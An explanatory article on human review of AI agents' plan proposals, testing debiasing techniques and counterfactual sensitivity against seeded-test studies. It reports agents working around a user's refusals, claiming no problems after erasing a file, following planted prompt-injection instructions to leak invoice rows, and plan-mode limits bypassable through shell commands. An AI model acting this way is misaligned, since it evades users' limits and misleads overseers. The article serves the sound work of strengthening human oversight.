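# Consider-the-opposite, pre-mortems and devil's advocacy as safeguards on AI plan proposals

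## What an approver sees when an AI proposes a plan

Considering the opposite, the pre-mortem and devil's advocacy are meant to make people look at the case against a decision before they commit to it. Psychologists and managers developed them for decisions based on people's own reasoning or that of their colleagues. Since 2025, it has become common for an AI system to write a plan that a person must approve or reject before the system carries it out. Often the person reads only the case in favour. It is an open question whether the older techniques help with that decision, and whether the AI system should have to write down the case against its own plan.

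### How an agent asks for approval

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools such as a file system, a mailbox or a database. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting, and repeating until it finishes or needs a person's input. Given photos of the receipts from a business trip, for example, an agent would transcribe each one, categorise the expense and file the claim through the employer's system. Because an agent can act through its tools, its mistakes can go beyond a chatbot's wrong answer to include actions such as deleting a file. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists human oversight among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

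Several widely used coding agents have a "plan mode", in which the agent explores and drafts but holds off on changes. Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026), in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, announced that Google had switched it on by default for all users of its command-line agent. According to Google's documentation, *Plan Mode*, the agent studies the task, discusses a strategy with the user and waits for informal agreement. It then writes a formal plan, which the user can approve, send back with comments or cancel. According to xAI's *Plan Mode*, its agent's approval screen appears even when the user has turned on automatic approval for other actions, and even when the plan is empty.

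The agent submits a plan proposal, which describes the steps it intends to take. The approver is the person whose consent the agent needs before carrying them out.

Plan mode does not reliably stop an agent from acting before a person approves its plan. xAI's documentation warns that shell commands can still write to files during planning, because plan mode blocks only the editing tools. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) reports that when he inspected Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in December 2025, the editing tools were still in place and the restriction relied on instructions repeated to the model. When Google's agent runs from an unattended script, the software approves the plan itself and continues.

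Suppose a small clinic wants to move its appointment records to a new booking system. The practice manager gives the job to an agent, and on Friday afternoon the agent submits this:

> This plan moves appointment records to the new system. On Friday at 18:00, close online booking and export all appointment records from the old system. On Saturday, convert them to the new system's format and load them. On Sunday, check that both systems hold the same number of records, and send test reminders. On Monday, reopen booking on the new system at 07:00 and delete the old copy at 12:00. The clinic closes at weekends, so the move disrupts no appointments. Deleting the old copy keeps staff from booking in the wrong system and leaves patient data in one place.

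A busy manager could read it in under a minute and find nothing false in it.

### Approving a plan and approving an action

The manager could instead have told the agent to ask before each action. Users of Anthropic's products can always allow some actions, require approval for others and block the rest. An agent might, for example, read a calendar freely but need approval to send an invitation. This suits simple tasks, but Anthropic concedes that when a task takes dozens of actions, people sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts. The company presents plan mode as the remedy because the user makes one decision about the overall strategy and can still interrupt later.

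Approving an action and approving a plan are different judgments. A request to approve an action comes late and is narrow. By Monday noon the manager knows how the weekend went and whether reception has been complaining all morning, but is asked to approve only one delete command. Approval of the plan comes early, when changing course only requires editing a document, but the manager consents to step 5 before anyone has seen the result of step 3.

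Refusing a plan also differs from refusing a permission request. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115 others. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and kept working. The interviewee felt that it had worked around the refusals and could not tell whether its new approach respected the limits they were meant to enforce. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people specify whether they are refusing an action or an approach. Plan review is a good time to refuse an approach because the approver can see all of it.

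Plan review is also becoming one of the few points at which a person is asked for approval. In August 2026 Anthropic began making automated checks the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that a classifier allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks risky ones, instead of prompting the user about each. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and it reports that users reject plans far more often than single requests. So people give plans at least some attention, and what a plan contains matters more as the other prompts disappear.

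### Why the agent usually knows more

The agent has normally read more of the relevant material than the approver will, and it may have weighed designs that the approver never hears about. In the version of Claude Code that Ronacher examined, the instructions told the model to explore the code, design an approach and review the critical files. They called for a final plan short enough to scan quickly and included the line "Include only your recommended approach, not all alternatives." An unofficial copy of a later version, *System Reminder*, has the same line, along with a suggestion that several agents might design a complex change from different perspectives, in which case any rival designs would be left out of the plan file.

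This is reasonable enough, since people read short plans and skip long ones. Google's agent may put different options to the user before it drafts anything, so the user can see the alternatives in conversation even if the final document omits them. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for engineers, leaves them to ask for the case against a plan, so they don't hear it if they forget. Its sample plan lists the files that will change, the order of work, the tests, and a single risk (a limit on how many requests another system accepts) with its remedy. The lesson tells engineers to ask what the change could break, which step is riskiest, and which options Claude decided against.

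Approvers see only part of the rest of the process. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed understood what they could inspect, such as changes, logs and outputs, but were much less sure how the agent made decisions. Almost half described their understanding as partial or absent. In the survey, 73.0% of respondents claimed full understanding, but such self-ratings tend to run high, and 62.6% of the same respondents doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. More disclosure would not necessarily help, as 42.1% said they sometimes skip the agent's displayed reasoning, or stop reading it early, because of time, fatigue or volume.

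The agent's advantage has limits, because it cannot warn an approver about an effect it has failed to detect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In one of its examples, an ordinary command to build a program can silently read the user's login keys if one of the program's components is malicious. The approver and the agent both see only a harmless-looking line of text. In one report, an agent announced that no problems had occurred right after it had erased a file. Among the reports of actual harm and demonstrated attacks that record how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases. People publish such reports because something failed, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary work, but it does show that agents can miss the damage they do.

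Approvers have information that agents lack. In the clinic, reception staff may have used a spare notes field for years to record which patients need an interpreter, but an agent would find only a mostly empty column of short text.

### Two biases and three techniques

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. A plan proposal gives the approver a conclusion before they have looked at any evidence. If an AI proposes that a clinic switch to a new system over the weekend and says the timing suits everyone, the clinic's manager is more likely to check that no one has booked a Sunday appointment than to ask which of the old system's fields the new one lacks.

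Overconfidence means being more certain than one's accuracy justifies. Someone who claims 90% confidence in each of a hundred forecasts and gets seventy right is overconfident. In plans, it shows up as schedules without slack and checks that nobody expects to fail. Step 3 of the clinic's plan compares the number of records in the two systems, but the plan includes no step for handling a mismatch.

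The three techniques are meant to interrupt these habits in different ways. People consider the opposite by asking why their current judgment might be wrong, or what would support the contrary judgment. In a pre-mortem, people assume that a plan has already failed and explain why. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a proposal, whatever they believe about it.

### Writing the case against into the plan

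Consider-the-opposite, pre-mortems and devil's advocacy all depend on someone making the effort to do them. A rule could make that effort routine by requiring every important plan to list the alternatives rejected and the strongest objections. A stated alternative is another course of action that the proposal lists as considered and rejected, and a stated objection is a reason against the plan that the proposal itself gives.

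The rule needs a threshold, because trivial changes such as renaming a variable don't need a list of objections. Reversibility is a sensible first criterion. Among the survey respondents who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests, and 23.4% would never allow it. Interviewees cared about whether they could undo the damage. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a permission request show whether and how the user can roll the action back. The concern is justified. Of the cases in which Zhong and colleagues could establish whether recovery was possible, 40% involved at least some permanent loss. Existing products already allow work that is hard to reverse to be handled differently. Google suggests an add-on for database migrations that would make the agent include safety checks and a way to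 reverse the migration, and Anthropic's lesson sends higher-risk changes to a technical lead or an architect for approval.

The clinic's plan clears any reasonable threshold. Under the rule, its five steps would stay as they are and two entries would follow them:

> I considered running both systems for two weeks, with reception entering every booking twice, and deleting the old copy at the end. I rejected this alternative because double entry takes staff time and the two calendars could stop matching. The strongest objection to my plan is that if the conversion maps a field wrongly, the record counts will still match on Sunday, and staff might notice only weeks later. With the old copy gone, the error would be unrecoverable.

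"Mapping" means matching fields in the old system to fields in the new one. If the new system has no field for the interpreter notes, the conversion may drop them even if it transfers every appointment, and a count of appointments will not reveal the loss.

With these entries, the manager can see that the deletion, which looked like housekeeping in the short version, would make a repairable mistake permanent. The manager may now wonder why the old copy can't stay untouched on a disk for a month. That would meet the objection without any double entry, but neither version of the plan mentions it. A manager who only weighs the weekend move against two weeks of double entry could easily approve the deletion anyway, and feel more careful for having read the extra lines.

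### Where the case against comes from

An approver can generate the case against a plan or receive it from somebody else. When people consider the opposite or run a pre-mortem, they produce the objections themselves, whereas a devil's advocate supplies them. A manager who has to imagine Monday's failure may remember the interpreter notes, which the agent would have no reason to mention. A supplied objection can include technical facts that the manager had no means of discovering, such as the weakness of the record count, but it is also easier to skim.

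The case against the plan may also be sincere or assigned. A receptionist who thinks the weekend move is reckless, and says so, offers sincere dissent, which is disagreement from someone who holds the opposing view. A colleague whom the manager has asked to attack the plan is doing a job, and everyone present knows it. An agent that writes an objection because a rule requires one is like the colleague, since it still recommends the plan. It is harder to determine whether a language model can hold an opposing view at all than whether the objection affected the system's choice.

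Finally, the case against a plan can come from the proposer or from someone else. The agent that wrote the plan is best placed to report which options it dropped, but it is also asking for approval. A separate reviewer doesn't have that conflict, but has less information about how the plan was made. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 39.1% of the practitioners who responded already check an agent's work with another tool or agent.

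Under the rule, the agent that proposes a plan is also assigned to write the case against it, and the approver receives that case ready-made. In consider-the-opposite and pre-mortem exercises, the people who must judge the plan think of the objections themselves. Devil's advocacy is closer to the rule, but the advocate is usually someone other than the plan's author. If any of these techniques works for people, that is therefore only indirect evidence for a rule that has an agent argue against its own plan.

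## When approval depends on whether the plan is sound

Whether the two extra entries in the clinic's plan did any good depends on what the manager would have done with a worse plan. If the manager would have approved the same five steps whether or not the conversion dropped the interpreter notes, the approval did not protect patients.

Counterfactual sensitivity is the degree to which an approver who accepts a sound plan would have refused an unsound one. As a formula:

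> counterfactual sensitivity = P(approve | sound plan) − P(approve | unsound plan)

P(approve | sound plan) is the share of sound plans that the approver accepts, and P(approve | unsound plan) is the share of unsound plans they accept. Counterfactual sensitivity is the first rate minus the second, so an approver who accepts 90% of sound plans and 30% of unsound ones has a sensitivity of 60 percentage points. An approver who never errs scores 100. Rubber-stamping, or approving at nearly the same rate whether or not the plan is sound, gives a score near zero. Refusing every plan or tossing a coin does too, which is why the formula needs both rates. The score is negative if the approver accepts a larger share of unsound plans than sound ones, which can happen when the unsound plans are better written.

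Researchers can't measure the figure from a single decision, because the manager sees only one version of the plan. They have to estimate it from many decisions about plans whose soundness they already know. They usually do this with a seeded test, in which they place a known bad item among ordinary ones to see whether the reviewer catches it.

### Tracking

The idea has a precedent in the theory of knowledge. In *Knowledge and Scepticism*, Nozick (1988) proposed two conditions that a true belief must meet to count as knowledge: the person would not believe the proposition if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. A belief that meets both conditions "tracks" the truth. In one example he discusses, a man driving through the countryside correctly identifies a barn, unaware that the region is full of papier-mâché copies. He would have believed the same of a copy, so he doesn't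 know that he is looking at a barn. If "approve" replaces "believe" and "sound" replaces "true", Nozick's conditions become the two halves of the formula, except that the formula uses rates instead of a yes or no.

The barn example also helps with choosing test plans. Nozick's condition concerns only what would or might have been the case if the belief were false, so copies in another country don't count against the driver. Similarly, the unsound plans in a test should be ones the agent might really have submitted. If a manager would refuse to email the patient list to a newspaper, that shows very little about whether they would reject a plan that drops fields. Tracking has many critics as a definition of knowledge, and Barrington's *Where Tracking Loses Traction* presents thirteen counterexamples. But an approver doesn't need a definition of knowledge, as long as the decision depends on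 whether the plan is sound.

Philosophers of moral responsibility use a similar test. Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, hold that people have "guidance control" over an action when it comes from their own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons. Given a strong reason against the action, they would recognise it and hold back, at least in a good range of circumstances. People can also recognise a reason without acting on it. Someone with agoraphobia may see every reason to go out and help a person in the street, and still be unable to leave the house. An approver may likewise notice the weak step in a plan and approve it anyway because they want to start their weekend. Counterfactual sensitivity measures what the approver decides, so noticing a flaw doesn't count unless it changes the decision.

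*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on both theories to explain "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. It sets two conditions for such control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts around it. Having a person in the loop isn't enough to satisfy this condition, since that person may lack the information or the options to change anything, or may press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. The second, tracing, requires that someone can trace the outcome back to at least one responsible human being. A signed approval identifies a person, but doesn't by itself help meet the tracking condition.

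The tracking condition applies to people and software together, so an approver's counterfactual sensitivity measures only part of it. An approver can also pass a test of that sensitivity for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, which was behind most of the wolves in its training photographs. Similarly, an approver who rejects sloppily written plans will appear to recognize unsound plans as long as the unsound plans are sloppily written. A fair test therefore needs sound and unsound plans that differ only in the flaw.

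### What an approval rate leaves open

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are unsafe. A perfect reviewer refuses only those 10, for an approval rate of 99%. A reviewer who refuses 10 requests at random also approves 99%, but on average lets through 9.9 of the 10 unsafe ones. Approving everything, which is the same as having no reviewer, gives a rate of 100%, only one percentage point above the perfect reviewer's.

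The general relation, with *u* for the share of requests that are unsafe, is:

> overall approval rate = (1 − *u*) × P(approve | safe) + *u* × P(approve | unsafe)

When *u* is 1%, raising P(approve | unsafe) from 0 to 100% raises the overall approval rate by only one percentage point. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code and takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands. Anthropic may well be right about the reflex, but the 97% is weak evidence for it, because perfectly careful users would approve the same share if 3% of the commands deserved refusal.

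A rising approval rate is just as hard to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Over seven months and 11,429 reviews, they approved 30.1% of submissions in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their experience. Approval of code by human authors in the same repositories fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient with everyone.

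Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. But the agents received updates during 2025, and better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. They acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, so their figures could mean either that reviewers stopped looking or that they had correctly learned there was less to find.

### One dangerous command

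Anthropic's August 2026 study did include an item known to be bad. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

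Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command they were shown, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts. Fatigue and habit are the obvious explanations for the drop, although each tester met only one such command, and those who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been less cautious to begin with.

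Calculating counterfactual sensitivity requires the refusal rate for ordinary commands as well as dangerous ones, and Anthropic does not report the testers' rate for ordinary commands. If they approved those as often as real users do, at 97%, their counterfactual sensitivity was about 11 points overall, 14 early in a session and 2 after 50 prompts. These estimates are rough because they combine data from testers and real users, but the testers' true overall figure is unlikely to be much higher, since it would have been 13.6 points even if they had approved every ordinary command.

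Anthropic published the result to justify making automated checks the default, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers were also working in an environment that the researchers had set up, so they had less reason to read the prompt than someone whose own database is at stake. But the dangerous commands stood out clearly, which should have made them easier to catch than most real ones, and people who know they are being evaluated tend to try harder. The 13.6% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for working programmers, though their real rate is unlikely to be anywhere near 100%.

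Users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts, but this difference is poor evidence that they judge plans well. A user may reject a plan because it doesn't match the request, because they have just thought of something to add, or because asking for another draft takes no effort. If 10 of every 100 plans are unsound and users reject all 10, the other 29 plans they reject are sound. If users reject sound and unsound plans at the same 39% rate, their counterfactual sensitivity is zero.

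### The same request on four screens

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured both halves of the formula. They studied requests that look harmless until one knows what came before. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name is unremarkable. The deletion in the clinic's plan also depends on an earlier step, since it is harmless only if the conversion worked and can't be undone if it failed.

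Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half benign and half unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. They divided the volunteers into four groups of 20, each with a different screen. The first group saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second also saw the exact details of the command. The third saw a chronological log that also included the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done so far. The fourth saw the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which contained the same facts as the log but put the user's restriction at the top and joined the relevant events into one statement of what the action would do, with links to the evidence. For the invoices, participants read in this statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. They had to judge for themselves whether that broke the restriction.

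The approval rates below come from Hossain and colleagues, and the last three columns follow from them by calculation.

| Screen | Benign requests approved | Unsafe requests approved | Counterfactual sensitivity | d-prime | Lean towards approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 91.7% | 55.0% | 36.7 points | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact command | 90.0% | 43.3% | 46.7 points | 1.45 | 0.56 |
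| Chronological log | 87.5% | 32.5% | 55.0 points | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 85.8% | 24.2% | 61.7 points | 1.77 | 0.19 |

D-prime comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two kinds of thing apart from how ready they are to give one answer rather than the other. To calculate it, one converts each approval rate into a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, and subtracts:

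> d-prime = z(P(approve | sound)) − z(P(approve | unsound))

For the conventional prompt, 91.7% converts to a z-score of 1.383 and 55.0% to 0.126, and the difference between them gives a d-prime of 1.257. A d-prime of zero means that people can't tell sound requests from unsound ones. The average of the two z-scores measures the lean towards approval, which is zero for someone with no preference for either answer. The calculation assumes that impressions of sound and unsound requests both follow bell curves of equal width, and here it pools the decisions of 20 people, so the second decimal place is not very reliable.

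D-prime is useful because counterfactual sensitivity can change when people only become more cautious. If the group with the conventional prompt had kept its d-prime of 1.26 but lost its lean towards approval, it would have approved about 73.5% of benign requests and 26.5% of unsafe ones. Its counterfactual sensitivity would have risen from 37 points to 47, although nobody had become better at telling the requests apart. In the actual study, d-prime rose and the lean towards approval fell with each richer screen, so participants both discriminated better and became more cautious.

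Most of the improvement came with the extra facts. Counterfactual sensitivity rose by 18 points between the conventional prompt and the log, and by another 7 between the log and the ledger. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. For benign requests, they estimate a loss of 1.7 points (interval from a loss of 10.9 to a gain of 7.5). The ledger may be better than a list of the same facts, or it may make no difference. Where a violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

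Reading the facts also takes effort. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt, 39 with the log and 33 with the ledger, and participants rated the log and ledger as considerably more demanding. Unpaid volunteers who make 12 decisions in 20 minutes may tolerate the extra effort more readily than someone who approves requests all day.

The study supports giving approvers facts that bear on the decision, but it gives weaker support for asking an agent to write objections. The log and the ledger relied on a recorder that captured what the agent did and ignored the agent's own account of it, whereas an objection is the agent's own account. A plan that hasn't started also has no record of events to show approvers.

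In another experiment, the result depended heavily on which excessive actions the participants saw. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on every action approved 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the excessive ones, a counterfactual sensitivity of about 54 points. Among the excessive actions, 88.2% of these participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 20.6% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. The sensitivity would have been about 6 points if Yan had tested only the phone call, and over 73 with only the public post.

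Yan also found that people's sense of control was a poor guide to how well they were protected. Another group wrote standing rules for the agent in advance, such as always asking before it spent money. This group blocked about 20 points less of the unrequested activity than the people who decided every action, mostly because they approved the requests that their own rules had referred back to them. Their ratings of their control did not differ reliably from the other participants' ratings. A manager who feels more careful after reading a stated objection could likewise be no better protected.

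Experts also accept wrong AI output. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system in which three language-model agents judge teaching videos, and reports a test in which errors were planted in the output that experts checked. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct judgments. They caught 51% of the false positives, in which the system reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of the false negatives, in which it missed something that was. The missing notes field in the clinic's plan is the second kind of error.

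### Testing an added statement

An experiment can test whether stating an objection or alternative helps. Researchers would prepare sound and unsound versions of the same plans, add the statement to half of the sound versions and half of the unsound ones, and show each approver only one version of any plan. They would then compare the counterfactual sensitivity of approvers who had the statement with that of approvers who did not.

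Four results are possible, illustrated here with invented figures. In every row, approvers who see no statement accept 90% of sound plans and 50% of unsound ones, so their baseline counterfactual sensitivity is 40 points and their d-prime is 1.28.

| Effect of the statement | Sound plans approved | Unsound plans approved | Counterfactual sensitivity | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better discrimination | 90% | 30% | 60 points | 1.81 |
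| General caution | 80% | 33% | 47 points | 1.28 |
| Persuasion | 96% | 68% | 28 points | 1.28 |
| No effect | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 1.28 |

A rule requiring objections is supposed to improve discrimination, so that approvers better distinguish sound plans from unsound ones. With general caution, approvers refuse more plans of both kinds. This could still be worth having where a bad plan does far more damage than a delayed good one, but a company could get the same result by telling approvers to be stricter. Persuasion is the outcome to worry about, because a plan that admits a weakness may look more trustworthy, leading approvers to accept more plans of both kinds. If a study tested only unsound plans, caution would look the same as discrimination. Counting only how many approvers found the statement helpful wouldn't distinguish any of the four outcomes.

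The clinic's plan shows why it is hard to write an objection that helps a manager tell a sound plan from an unsound one. The agent objected that the record count would not catch a wrongly mapped field. That is true whether or not the new system has a field for the interpreter notes, so an agent could attach the same objection to a sound version of the plan and to an unsound one. Alone, the objection can only make the manager warier of both. It helps the manager tell them apart if it leads to a further step, such as asking reception which fields they use or asking the agent for a list of fields that have no match. An objection that named the unmatched field would identify the flaw directly, but the agent would have to know that the field mattered.

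The agent should therefore write the statements in such a test as it would in normal use. If the researchers wrote them, they would know where the flaw was and could point to it, so approvers would do better in the test than at work. Both the sound and flawed versions of a plan need a statement, because if objections appeared only on flawed plans, approvers could reject those plans without judging the objections. The design can also compare prompts that make users examine a plan for themselves. Because it measures only what approvers decide, it works whether or not the reasons an AI gives are its real ones.

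Such a test would need about 2,000 decisions, roughly 500 in each of the four cells, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement in counterfactual sensitivity. It would need more if each person made several decisions. Hossain and colleagues had 120 in each cell, which helps explain why they could not settle whether the ledger beat the log.

### Limits of seeded tests

Half of the requests in the ledger study were unsafe. Unsafe requests are presumably far rarer in ordinary use, and people miss a larger share of things that rarely appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase or a T among Ls. Making the targets rare can raise the share people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%.

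Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. The rarity of targets had no reliable effect on d-prime, a measure of how well people tell targets from non-targets. But it made people much readier to answer that nothing was there, a very large effect (Hedges' *g* = 1.80, where 0.8 counts as large). Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. The shift was greater when people were told after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people learn to expect nothing after a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers.

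If approvers behave in the same way, an interface that did well in a test where half the requests were unsafe could do much worse in an office. Someone with the ledger group's d-prime of 1.77 who got used to sound requests and came to approve 99% of them would also approve about 71% of unsafe requests, up from 24%. Their counterfactual sensitivity would fall from 62 points to 28. They would be as able as before to tell unsafe requests from sound ones, but would need much stronger signs of a problem before refusing.

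The visual-search results may not fully apply to plans, because reading a five-step plan is slower and more deliberate than scanning a suitcase. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses are hasty responses that people correct if they get the chance. An approver can sometimes reopen a plan, but not after the agent has deleted the old copy. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* drew on millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport scanning and found that players were very poor at spotting the rarest items. The plan that would ruin a clinic's records is probably similarly rare.

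A study that included unsound plans at a realistic rate would need an enormous number of approvers, because most of them would never see one. An organisation could instead mix deliberately unsound plans into real work. Many countries require airports to test screeners this way, with software that adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and tells the screener immediately afterwards that it was not real.

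Seeding also changes what it measures. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a T that appeared in only 10% of displays. When the researchers scattered extra displays with a known T among the real ones, the students found more of the real targets. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit was greater for whichever kind appeared more often among the extras. If an office regularly planted plans with no backup, its approvers would probably get good at spotting missing backups, but the office would learn little from the test results about how well they spot dropped fields. Seeding is also not always the best use of people's time. In the breast-screening task in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not work better than having a second person screen the same images.

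People also behave differently when they know they are being watched. Becker and colleagues mention an experiment in which filming participants improved their detection overall but did not reduce the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. Approvers who have been told about a seeded test may read every plan as a possible trap. That is fine if the seeding is permanent, but if it stops after a month, the results will be a misleading guide to how they review plans afterwards.

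Experiments on choice blindness suggest that the simpler check of asking approvers why they approved a plan and judging their reasons would not work. In the original experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then used a card trick to hand them the other one and asked them to explain their choice. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87% of the swaps went unnoticed at the time, and some participants justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. A manager could likewise explain fluently why the weekend move is safe without describing how they reached the decision.

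*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) complicates that result. It repeated the experiment on a computer with photographs and measured participants' pupils. The 41 participants objected to 56% of the swaps as they happened. After the researchers explained the trick and showed them all the pairs, they correctly identified 84% of the swaps. Their pupils had widened at swapped pictures even when they said nothing. Of the ten people who never objected during the experiment, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight said they had made up reasons for choices that weren't theirs.

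People who defend a choice they never made have often noticed the switch. An approval in a seeded test therefore doesn't show that the approver missed the flaw. Some of Anthropic's testers may have seen the dangerous command, assumed that it belonged to the study and clicked approve. A clearer proposal would help approvers who miss a flaw, but those who notice it and keep quiet need to believe that refusing is welcome. Grassi and colleagues could tell the two groups apart because they asked again afterwards. A test of plan approval could do the same by showing approvers the plans again and asking which ones had worried them.

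## Considering the opposite

A manager who has read the clinic's weekend plan and is about to approve it considers the opposite by first asking, "If I were going to refuse this, what would my reason be?" They can still approve the plan afterwards.

Asking a manager for reasons to refuse a plan gives them something specific to look for, which trying to be fair or reading more carefully does not. A manager who is told to be objective learns what sort of judgment to reach but not how to reach it, and most people who lean towards a plan think they are already being objective.

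### Asking for fairness

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared the two approaches in *Considering the opposite*, which reports two experiments with 150 participants altogether. One examined biased assimilation, in which people readily accept new evidence on a social issue if it suits their view and find fault with it if it doesn't. The other examined how people test their impressions of someone's personality. For example, a person who suspects that a new acquaintance is outgoing may ask only about parties, and the answers can seem to confirm the suspicion even if the acquaintance is shy.

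Lord and colleagues prompted some participants to consider the opposite with an explicit instruction, and others with materials that made the opposite possibility stand out. They asked a comparison group to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected people's judgments more than the request for fairness did. A wish to please the experimenters probably doesn't explain the difference, because the request for fairness made it more obvious what the experimenters wanted.

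Other kinds of encouragement have also worked poorly. Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just considered. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) describes earlier research in which neither a prize for the best estimate nor a warning about anchoring reduced the effect, even when people were told which way it would push them. Extra effort improves a judgment only if people already have a suitable strategy, according to *Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight* (Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues, 2007).

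### Writing down reasons against one's own answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, had already tried something similar on overconfidence. They gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers chose an answer and stated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. They did only this for one set of ten questions, but for another set they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer.

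Overconfidence here is average stated confidence minus the percentage of answers that were right. Without the list of reasons, the 68 volunteers with usable data were 72.0% confident and 62.9% correct, so they were overconfident by 9.1 percentage points. With the list, they were 69.7% confident and 66.9% correct, so they were overconfident by 2.8 points.

In a second experiment, 200 other volunteers chose an answer and then wrote just one reason supporting it, one reason against it, or one of each.

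| What people wrote | People analysed | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reason for and against both answers | 68 | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| One reason supporting their answer | 66 | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One reason against their answer | 55 | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One reason of each kind | 68 | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

Writing a supporting reason had almost no effect. Koriat and colleagues infer that people look for supporting reasons anyway. The result also suggests that the extra work of writing did not cause the improvement in the first experiment. Writing a single contrary reason had a modest effect. Overconfidence fell too little to be statistically reliable, but a more sensitive measure, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence, improved from 0.015 to 0.009. People also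 found contrary reasons hard to produce. Eleven of the 66 people asked for one wrote only or mostly supporting reasons, and Koriat and colleagues left them out of the main analysis.

The group that wrote one supporting and one contrary reason, the task closest to writing a plan proposal with an objection, did not reliably improve. Neither did another 44 people who wrote their reasons before choosing an answer. Koriat and colleagues noticed that when people wrote both, the contrary reason was seldom independent of the supporting one and sometimes only qualified it. An agent that has just argued for the weekend move could easily write such an objection, for instance that Saturday's conversion might run late.

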